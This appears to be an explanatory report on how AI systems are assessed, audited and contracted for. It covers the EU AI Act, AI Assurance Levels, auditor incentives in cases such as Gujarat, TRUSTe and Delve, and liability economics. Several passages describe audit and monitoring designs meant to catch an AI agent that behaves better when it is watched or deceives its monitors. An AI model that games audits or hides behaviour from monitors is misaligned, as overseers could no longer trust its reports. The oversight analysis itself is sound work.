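The AI Act requires an assessment of each high-risk AI system before it goes on the market, covering matters such as risk management, data and technical documentation. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The procedure for these uses, set out on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, does not involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

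*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks its design and development process. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. This is not certification, because no outside body has issued a statement. A notified body's identification number follows the mark only if one took part, so a buyer can tell whether one did.

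Notified bodies are involved in two areas. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must use one unless it has fully applied the EU's official "harmonised" standards. AI safety components in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, follow the procedure for that product, which may require a notified body. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the examination can go well beyond paperwork, with notified bodies able to access the training data and the model and ask for more evidence. The paper also reports that no systematic method for AI is yet accepted among notified bodies, and that there may be too few of these bodies.

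As of December 2026, none of these assessments is compulsory. The July amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

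The first of the standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A provider who follows it is therefore presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, which BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) identifies as Article 17, on quality management. The other standards were still in development in October, so a provider cannot yet gain this presumption for how its product behaves.

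Buyers will still encounter unassessed systems after 2027. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A retailer's refund agent appears to fit none of the high-risk categories, so this procedure is unlikely to give the retailer any evidence about it.

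### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues instead propose auditing the whole company behind a frontier AI system, meaning a system no more than about a year behind the most capable. They argue that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead, because the company also runs internal models, custom versions and tools with wider permissions. They use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

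| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's programming interface, with some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the system's internals, test logs, incident records and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
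| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything, extensive monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company complies with an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion |

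At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers get. At AAL-3, the auditor can by default examine everything the company does. AAL-4 borrows from the methods used to verify arms-control treaties, and its conclusions should be reliable even if a well-funded company is trying to deceive the auditor.

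Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought the upper two levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

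The scheme's main advantage is that readers learn what the auditor assumed. An ISO certificate sounds more definite than an AAL-1 finding, but it doesn't list what the audit could have missed. The retailer still wouldn't learn much about its refund agent from the levels, because they concern the company that made the underlying model, while claims A to C depend on the prompts, tools and payment rules that somebody added later. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system in this way.

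### Why a certified management system says little about claims A to C

Two suppliers of refund agents could both obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if one enforces the $200 limit in the payment system and the other only writes it into the model's instructions. Both may have identified excessive refunds as a risk, put a manager in charge of it, documented their response and reviewed it every year. In the airline tests by Hong and colleagues, an agent whose rules were enforced by the system never broke them, while one that only had the rules in its instructions broke them in at least 20% of runs.

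For claim B, an auditor of the management system would want to see a policy on customer data, an owner for that policy and records of staff training. But the labels and tool permissions in a particular version of the software determine whether the agent can email Leo's address to Dana, and the auditor might never examine them.

Certification leaves another gap for claim C, because under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A supplier could decide that misstating the refund policy in 2% of replies is tolerable, record the decision, monitor the rate and still conform to the standard. The retailer might have chosen a stricter limit, but the certificate wouldn't show what limit the supplier had set.

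People who defend certifying management systems reply that well-run companies build better products. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call the claim a widely accepted premise and say that proving it would take long-term studies in many fields. They list ISO/IEC 42001 among the guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves.

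Their own method examines both the process and its results. An assessor interviews everyone from the company's leaders to the people the system affects, and inspects the data, models and experimental results. They tried it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. Examining both process and results is sensible because a good process can still produce a bad system, and a system can test well by luck, but two trials are limited evidence for the method.

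A management system is more relevant to what happens after a failure. A supplier that logs incidents and has named someone to act on them will probably notice a wrongly paid refund sooner than one that does neither. This gives the retailer a reason to prefer the certified supplier, but not a reason to believe claim A.

### What a pass tells a buyer

How much a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence depends on how much more likely the audit is to pass a vendor that meets the standard than one that doesn't. Suppose 60 of every 100 vendors meet a standard. The audit passes 57 of those 60 (95%) and wrongly passes 12 of the other 40 (30%). Of the 69 certified vendors, 57 meet the standard, so a certificate raises the probability that a vendor meets it from 60% to about 83%.

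Now suppose the audit passes 95% of both groups. It issues 57 certificates to vendors that meet the standard and 38 to vendors that do not. A certified vendor then has a 60% chance (57 out of 95) of meeting the standard, the same as before the audit, so the buyer learns nothing from the certificate. An auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays may have a reason to pass more vendors that do not meet the standard.

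The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of vendors that meet the standard ÷ pass rate of the rest)

In the first case the odds go from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.95 ÷ 0.30) = 4.75, which is a probability of 83%. In the second case the ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same. Improving the audit would help mainly if it caught more of the bad vendors. If it passed every good vendor instead of 95% of them, the probability would still be about 83%. If it wrongly passed only 5% of the bad vendors instead of 30%, the probability would rise to 97%.

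Buyers seldom know those two rates separately, but the overall pass rate can still help them judge a certificate. If 60 of 100 vendors meet the standard and 95 pass, at least 35 certificates went to vendors that fall short. Some pass rates are high because vendors fix what the auditor finds and then deserve to pass. A buyer can ask the auditor how many applicants had to make changes before passing, and what they changed.

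The discussion so far concerns the probability that the vendor meets the standard, but the retailer wants to know whether claim A is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the vendors that meet a management-system standard enforce their refund limits in code, compared with 40% of those that don't. The retailer should put the chance that a vendor enforces the limit at 46% before seeing any certificate, and at 48% after seeing one from the better of the two audits. An equally accurate audit of claim A itself would raise the chance from 46% to 73%. The gap between 48% and 73% comes from what the auditor examined, since accuracy is the same in both cases.

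### When the system changes

A certificate describes the system the auditor saw, but the retailer may be running a different one within weeks. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They note that adding a tool, loosening a filter or changing which model handles a request can alter a system's behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same.

The effect of a change depends on which claim the finding supports. If the supplier installs a new model or rewrites the prompt, an earlier measurement of how often the agent misstates the refund policy no longer applies, because the error rate depended on the old model and its instructions. The finding on claim A still holds after either change if it rests on a rule in the payment system, which works the same way whatever the model does.

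Adding a new tool is more dangerous to claim A. If the retailer lets the agent issue store credit and nobody adds the approval rule to that tool, the agent can give away $500 at a time. The auditor's finding about refunds is still true, but it doesn't cover losses through store credit.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider planned and documented those changes at the original assessment. A substantial modification is harder to define for an AI system than for a lift, and Brundage and colleagues observe that nobody has yet agreed how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification.

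**Frozen configurations.** deVadoss proposes tying the claim to an exact configuration of model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. The configuration is identified by a digest, a short code computed from all of these, which changes if any of them changes. The claim also specifies a maximum failure rate, the assumed mix of cases, a confidence level and an expiry point. The claim lapses and a fallback takes over if the digest doesn't match, the expiry point is reached or monitoring raises an alarm. For the refund agent, the fallback could be human staff.

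This is strict, since correcting a typo in the prompt would void the claim. It is also incomplete, because a digest can detect a change in anything on the list, but not a new kind of fraud or a change in what customers ask for. A retailer that rents a model over the internet can't compute a digest of the model itself, and would have to trust the supplier's version number.

The mixture of cases must be checked separately because a company can make its system look better by overstating the share of easy cases. Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of simple requests and 6% of disputed ones, and the certificate requires a failure rate below 1%. If 20% of real requests are disputed, the true failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 6% = 1.6%. If the retailer declares that only 5% are disputed, the calculated rate is about 0.78%, which would qualify for a certificate.

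deVadoss would compare the declared mixture with actual traffic afterwards and fine the company according to the difference. The fine would be lowest, on average, for an honest declaration. It still could not secure complete honesty, because the gain from a small exaggeration grows in proportion to its size while the fine grows with its square, so a small enough exaggeration always pays. A heavier fine reduces the failure rate that a company can hide. In the general case, the limit on the hidden part falls with the square root of the fine, so halving it takes a fine four times as heavy.

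**Expiry and repeated tests.** Frequent expiry means frequent recertification, which gives an unacceptable system more chances to pass. If such a system has a 5% chance of passing each test and takes a fresh test every month, it has a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year.

One remedy is to halve the permitted chance of error at each attempt, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Each test is then harder to pass than the last, even for good systems. To show a failure rate below 1%, the first test would need 368 records without a failure and the twelfth would need 1,126. deVadoss describes a trade-off between this scheme and one in which each successful certification restores some of the allowance for error. The second scheme lets good systems stay certified and limits the proportion of certificates that are wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that there will probably be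 none.

**Continuous audit.** Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year and examine each major release or serious incident as it happens, while software continuously monitors for changes in configuration and behaviour. A certificate would automatically become invalid when a condition it depended on stopped being true.

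Locherer and colleagues describe safety performance indicators, monitors that each test whether a particular claim in the safety argument still holds. In their example, five missed detections in a row by a system that detects people would show that the argument had failed and start an investigation. For claim A, the trigger could be a single unapproved refund above $200, and for claim C, the monitor could track the error rate in a weekly sample of replies.

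deVadoss would also draw the audit sample from live requests. The auditor chooses at random which of the coming requests to check and publishes a sealed record of the choice, which nobody can read or alter. After the agent has handled them all, the auditor opens the record and judges the chosen cases. The agent can't behave better for the audit because nothing distinguishes those requests when they arrive. The method requires someone independent to judge the results afterwards, which is easy for an unapproved refund and slower for a misleading sentence. deVadoss tested these mechanisms only in simulations with made-up data, so nobody yet knows how well they would work on a deployed agent.

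Incident counts leave out the cost of suspending a system whenever its certificate lapses. Suppose the error rate of a retailer's AI agent has risen to 2%, human staff make errors on 1% of requests, and an average error costs $100. Switching to staff saves an average of $1 per request in errors. If staff cost $4 more per request than the agent, the retailer loses an average of $3 per request by switching, even though there are fewer errors.

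## What makes auditors report truthfully

None of these methods help if the auditor falsifies the results. In most markets the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. The best evidence on how badly this conflict of interest distorts audits, and whether a different arrangement helps, comes from factories in western India.

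### An experiment with factory audits

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Normally, the factory hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's cooperation. They studied 473 factories in two industrial regions and put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

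- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to pay for proper measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

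The engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors.

Many of the usual audits were fabricated. For airborne dust, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, and they placed 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found 59% of factories over the limit and only 19% in that band. Some auditors probably never took samples. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000.

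Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest firms signing up.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water, or by between 0.11 and 0.14 if readings from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator, which was likely to act on better information only when a reading was far above the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times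 the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Accuracy pay may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could win business by being known as lenient, even with repeat checks. Random assignment would help little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

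### Why untrustworthy websites bought trust seals

Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit, but a website chooses whether to apply for a trust seal, a logo showing that an outside organisation has approved the site. The value of the seal therefore also depends on which sites apply.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without seals among roughly half a million of the most visited websites. He relied on SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on, to determine whether each site was actually trustworthy. Its software entered a fresh email address into each sign-up form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

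Of 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The useless audit in the earlier certificate calculation passed good and bad vendors at the same rate. TRUSTe did worse, because untrustworthy sites were more likely to hold its seal than trustworthy ones (0.38% compared with 0.17%). A visitor who understood this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal, although about 95% of the sites with it passed the tests.

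One innocent explanation is that complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test and are also more likely to want a seal. To account for this, Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme and that a third was on its customer list by mistake. Removing all three would still leave a failure rate of 5.1%. The objection about privacy is fairer, because TRUSTe's rules did not forbid a site to send hundreds of emails a week. But a visitor who sees a "trust" seal on a sign-up form probably cares about junk mail, even if the seal's rules don't cover it.

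Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people the other side least wants. A site with something to hide has a lot to gain from looking respectable, so it will apply if the seal is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' statements about themselves, and had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that an issuer that charges for each certificate earns nothing by turning an applicant away.

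Users should eventually learn to ignore a seal like this, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that the seal survives because some users learn slowly and others never do. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, so later applicants could benefit from being associated with them. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The later figure is below 5.4% because it includes less visited sites.) Edelman had no test results from the 1990s, so he judged the early members by their later behavior.

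A competing seal programme, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Of its 287 sites, 3 (1.0%) failed. Edelman treats this as a modest success, but the difference from other sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or forms, BBBOnLine sites were estimated to be more likely to fail. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new ones.

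### The Delve allegations

Delve is a US start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who worked for one of the start-up's customers, alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and passed them to audit firms to sign.

The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to 494 SOC 2 reports, most of them apparently drafts. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them. Of the 494, 259 were Type 2 reports, which include an accountant's tests. According to DeepDelver, all 259 contained the same tests and the same results, down to a missing verb in the sentence explaining that there had been no security incidents. All 259 also recorded that the company had lost no customers during the period. If each company had a 95% chance of losing none, the chance that none of the 259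 lost any is about 1 in 600,000.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing reports or faking evidence. It acknowledged giving customers a draft report to edit, but said licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final version. It attributed the overlap in wording to standard lists of controls and templates that the auditors provide.

That would explain why the reports list the same controls. It explains identical test results less well, unless those were placeholders that auditors later replaced. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for some customers and found that only the digital signature had changed. The dispute is therefore about what the auditors did between the draft and the signature, and nobody has settled that publicly.

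In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik conceded that the company had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits, and stopped all automation that interacted with auditors' work. Kaushik also described the leak as a cyberattack and the articles as a smear campaign built partly on fabricated claims. But he said the attacker stole Delve's audit-tracking spreadsheet, which suggests that the spreadsheet, at least, is genuine. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar called "parting ways".

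The low price was a warning sign that any buyer could have noticed, as it was in Gujarat. DeepDelver describes haggling Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for SOC 2, with a second certification and a 200-hour security test included. Even if the full $6,000 went to the security testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour.

IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports of controls that nobody properly tested. The problem may extend beyond one company. In the Journal of Accountancy, Carl Mayes of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants complained that some audit firms depend too heavily on outside platforms without applying their own judgement. The institute has told its peer reviewers, accountants who check other firms' work, to look for this.

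### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

An auditor can even be an employee of the company under audit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let approved employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out certification work on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all itself. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor.

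Investigators found that the FAA did not properly understand MCAS. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the change. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need.

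People still disagree about how much of this to blame on delegation. In its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, a House of Representatives committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's certifying employees had conflicts of interest. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the certifying employees who responded perceived undue pressure. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had judged the delegation system effective overall. Defenders of delegation can point to decades in which flying became much safer while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification. The two pilots' deception could also have happened if the FAA had done all the work itself, since an outside examiner still depends on what the company discloses.

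In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses for this role, and it is illegal for a supervisor to interfere with their certification work. As with random assignment in Gujarat, the company loses some control over who examines it, but Boeing still pays these employees' salaries.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

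New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require audits of AI systems. Enforced since July 2023, it bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no passing score.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants. Nobody can tell from these counts how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that dislikes its audit results can avoid publishing them by concluding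 that a recruiter makes the real decision.

The city's enforcement has had an outside check, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When auditors from the State Comptroller's office examined the same companies for a report in December 2025, they found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those may turn out to be lawful, since the state's auditors could not see inside the hiring process either, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the agency's reviews were not very thorough.

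The law fails before any audit begins, because each company decides whether to be audited. The auditors may have been honest in every audit that employers published.

### Cyber Essentials and the problem of selection

Some certificates seem to be associated with better outcomes. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that began in 2014, requires organisations to have five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. To get the ordinary certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. For the stricter Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's computers.

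The UK government reports that organisations with the certificate make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. This looks like the opposite of the TRUSTe result, but selection could again be part of the explanation, because careful organisations may be the ones that apply. Suppose a group of organisations without the certificate makes 100 claims and a group of the same size with it makes 8. If the certified group was careful enough to have made only 25 claims anyway, certification cut its claims from 25 to 8, or by 68%. Selection could explain the whole difference only if applicants were already about twelve times less likely to claim before they applied. That seems a large gap, but nobody has run an experiment that would rule it out.

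Insurance could distort the figure in another way. Small UK organisations can get a basic cyber policy with their certification, and an owner who never shopped for insurance may forget to claim on it. If the comparison includes those policies, it overstates the benefit.

Mandatory certification provides a better test because it includes firms that would never have volunteered. The wealth manager St. James's Place required its partner firms, some 2,800 small businesses, to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. The drop can't be explained by security-conscious firms being more likely to volunteer. However, there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved its partners' security in other ways at the same time. It is also technically plausible that the protections work, because many common attacks exploit software that hasn't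 been updated.

How much selection matters depends on what the certificate is used for. If careful suppliers tend to hold a certificate, a retailer can use it to choose one, even if certification never made any supplier more careful. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know whether it causes suppliers to improve. Once every supplier must be certified, the certificate helps the retailer tell them apart only to the extent that assessors fail the careless ones.

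### Paying AI auditors differently

Companies mostly choose and pay their own AI auditors, as industrial plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Even the EU AI Act lets a provider that needs a notified body choose which one to use. The exception is certain biometric systems used by police, immigration and EU authorities, for which a public authority acts as the notified body.

Many proposals for making AI auditors more trustworthy concern their qualifications and conduct, such as accreditation, codes of ethics, and limits on how long an auditor may serve the same client. The experiment gives little reason to expect much from these alone, because Gujarat already had most of them when it had a 29% false-compliance rate. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their approval every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, no firm could audit the same factory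 more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports.

Raji, Xu and colleagues, who surveyed audit systems in several industries in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), favour a national board to oversee AI auditors. The Gujarat results support this if the board would repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, as the college engineers did. A board that only read the auditors' paperwork might have found nothing wrong with a dust reading just under the limit.

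Edelman wanted issuers of seals to be liable for negligent certification, and regulators to publish complaints about certified sites. Neither measure was part of the experiment. Liability should deter an auditor who expects to lose in court, but it may not reach everyone involved. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists a lawsuit that names Delve as a co-defendant over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, but Delve says it never audited anyone.

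Another option is for the relying party to choose and pay the auditor. The retailer could do this before buying a refund agent, or an insurer could do it before covering one. Research on credit ratings cited by Duflo and colleagues offers some indirect support. It compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. This option could be costly, since a hundred retailers might each pay for an audit of the same supplier.

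A shared fund avoids that duplication and comes closest to what the experiment tested. Suppliers of AI agents would pay a fixed fee into the fund, and a regulator or industry body would assign the auditors and have a second team repeat 20% of their tests. If an auditor invented ten results, the second team would have an 89% chance of retesting at least one of them.

With claim C, two honest auditors may disagree about whether a sentence misleads a customer, so the fund would have to measure how often honest auditors disagree before cutting anyone's pay. The second team would also need the same version of the agent. The engineers in Gujarat typically returned ten days after the auditor, and a supplier could replace the model in that time.

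Random assignment is harder when few auditors are qualified or when an auditor needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments would suit the deeper audits of frontier AI companies that Brundage and colleagues propose, some of which take several years.

The dirtiest factories in Gujarat also had reason to fear the regulator, which could disconnect their electricity. A supplier whose refund agent fails an audit faces no such penalty from a regulator, so the retailer would have to impose the consequence itself, by refusing to buy or by making payment depend on the audit result.

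## How a contract gives assurance

Making payment depend on an audit result requires a contract, because otherwise the supplier could demand the full price whatever the auditor found. In the contract, the retailer and the supplier agree on a term, for example that the refund agent will not pay out more than $200 without a person's approval. If the agent breaks the term, the retailer has to notice and prove the breach before the supplier pays a remedy. A supplier who expects all this has a reason to prevent the breach, and the contract improves the agent's behavior only through that incentive.

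How well the chain works depends on the claim. For claim A, the payment records show every amount and every approval, so the retailer can find and prove a breach in an afternoon. For claim B, the retailer may see no trace of a breach, especially if the supplier keeps the logs. For claim C, the evidence is spread over thousands of conversations, and the two sides can argue about whether a sentence was misleading.

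A broken promise about an error rate is hard to prove even with good records. Suppose the supplier promises that at most 1% of replies will misstate the refund policy, but the true rate is 2%. The retailer checks 300 random replies and claims a breach if six or more are wrong. It would catch this supplier about 56% of the time, but it would also accuse a supplier whose true rate was exactly 1% about 8% of the time.

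*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies a similar trade-off, using accuracy and cost figures for Claude Opus 4.1 and the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 coding tasks. The buyer agrees to pay for the stronger model, but payment depends on an audit of the results. If the buyer requires more evidence before withholding payment, honest suppliers go unpaid less often. But a supplier who secretly uses the weaker model also gets paid more often, so the buyer has to offer more money to make honesty worthwhile.

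### Rights that need no breach

Some useful contract terms take effect before anyone has broken a promise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that customers get a ban on training models with their data, audit rights to check compliance, and logs good enough to meet their own legal duties. It also recommends that the supplier report data breaches in time for the customer to meet its own reporting deadline, which is 72 hours under EU data-protection law. For the refund agent, an audit right could let the retailer send someone to read the code behind claim A. A notice clause may be the only way the retailer learns of a breach of claim B.

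The customer's right to end the contract is also valuable. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises customers to settle in advance how they will get their data back and what happens when the agreement ends. A retailer that can switch suppliers easily doesn't have to prove anything in court to put pressure on its supplier. If the retailer's account earns the supplier $300,000 a year, the threat of losing it may influence the supplier more than the threat of damages.

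Customers have to negotiate these rights before they sign. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that vendors may withhold details to protect their intellectual property or security, or because the contract gives the customer no right to see them. Even the US government struggles to secure audit rights, according to Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law. Writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, she explains that agencies usually buy AI as ordinary commercial software, so the vendor's standard terms are the starting point.

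### When a precaution pays for the supplier

A supplier that cares only about money will take a precaution costing *c* if

*c* < *d* × *q* × min(*H*, *K*)

Here *d* is how much the precaution lowers the chance of harm, *q* is the chance that the retailer proves the breach, *H* is the harm, and *K* is the liability cap, the most the contract can make the supplier pay. The last term is the smaller of *H* and *K*.

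Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a more general form. A party chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *q* the chance of a lawsuit if there is one, *h* the harm and *y* the party's assets. The best level of care for everyone together minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. A party therefore takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or can't pay for the whole harm. A liability cap has the same effect as a lack of assets.

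Suppose that a leak of customer data would do $2 million of harm and that the supplier's liability is capped at $100,000. The retailer notices half of all breaches and can prove half of those it notices, so *q* is 0.25. A precaution that lowers the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points is worth 0.1 × $2 million = $200,000 to everyone affected, but only 0.1 × 0.25 × $100,000 = $2,500 to the supplier. A supplier that considers only its own costs and savings won't spend $3,000 on it.

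The cap matters more than the difficulty of proof in this example. If the retailer could prove every breach, the precaution would be worth $10,000 to the supplier. If the retailer could prove only a quarter of them but the contract had no cap, the precaution would be worth $50,000. In theory, the contract could set damages at four times the harm for each proved breach to make up for the unproved ones, but courts in common-law countries are reluctant to enforce sums they regard as penalties.

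A cap on liability can be reasonable because the customer pays for unlimited liability through the price. If the chance of a leak were still 5% after the precaution, a supplier with no cap would expect to pay out 0.05 × 0.25 × $2 million = $25,000, and would charge at least that much extra. A retailer with good insurance might prefer the lower price, but the capped promise is unlikely to make the supplier much more careful.

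The condition leaves out reputation and future business, so it probably understates the incentives of a supplier that could lose many customers. It also assumes that the supplier knows how much each precaution helps, but with a new kind of AI agent the supplier may be largely guessing.

### Liability or regulation

A government could require the precaution by law instead of waiting for lawsuits. In a 1984 paper, Shavell pointed out that a party at fault may be unable to pay or may escape a lawsuit. He also considered whether the parties or the authorities know more about the risk, and how much regulation and lawsuits each cost to run.

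A supplier usually knows its own product better than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. Liability also often costs less to run, because courts only deal with cases in which something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone. The two weaknesses of lawsuits are reasons to prefer regulation, which works even on a company that has no money and that nobody would ever sue.

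In a hypothetical example of this conflict, a precaution costs $30,000 and lowers the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points. A leak would do $2 million of harm at one supplier and $100,000 at another, so the precaution is worth $200,000 at the first and $10,000 at the second. A regulator who can't tell the suppliers apart will require it of both, which wastes $20,000 at the second. Uncapped liability, with *q* at 0.25 as before, avoids this waste. The first supplier takes the precaution because it saves $50,000 in expected liability, but the second doesn't because it would save only $2,500.

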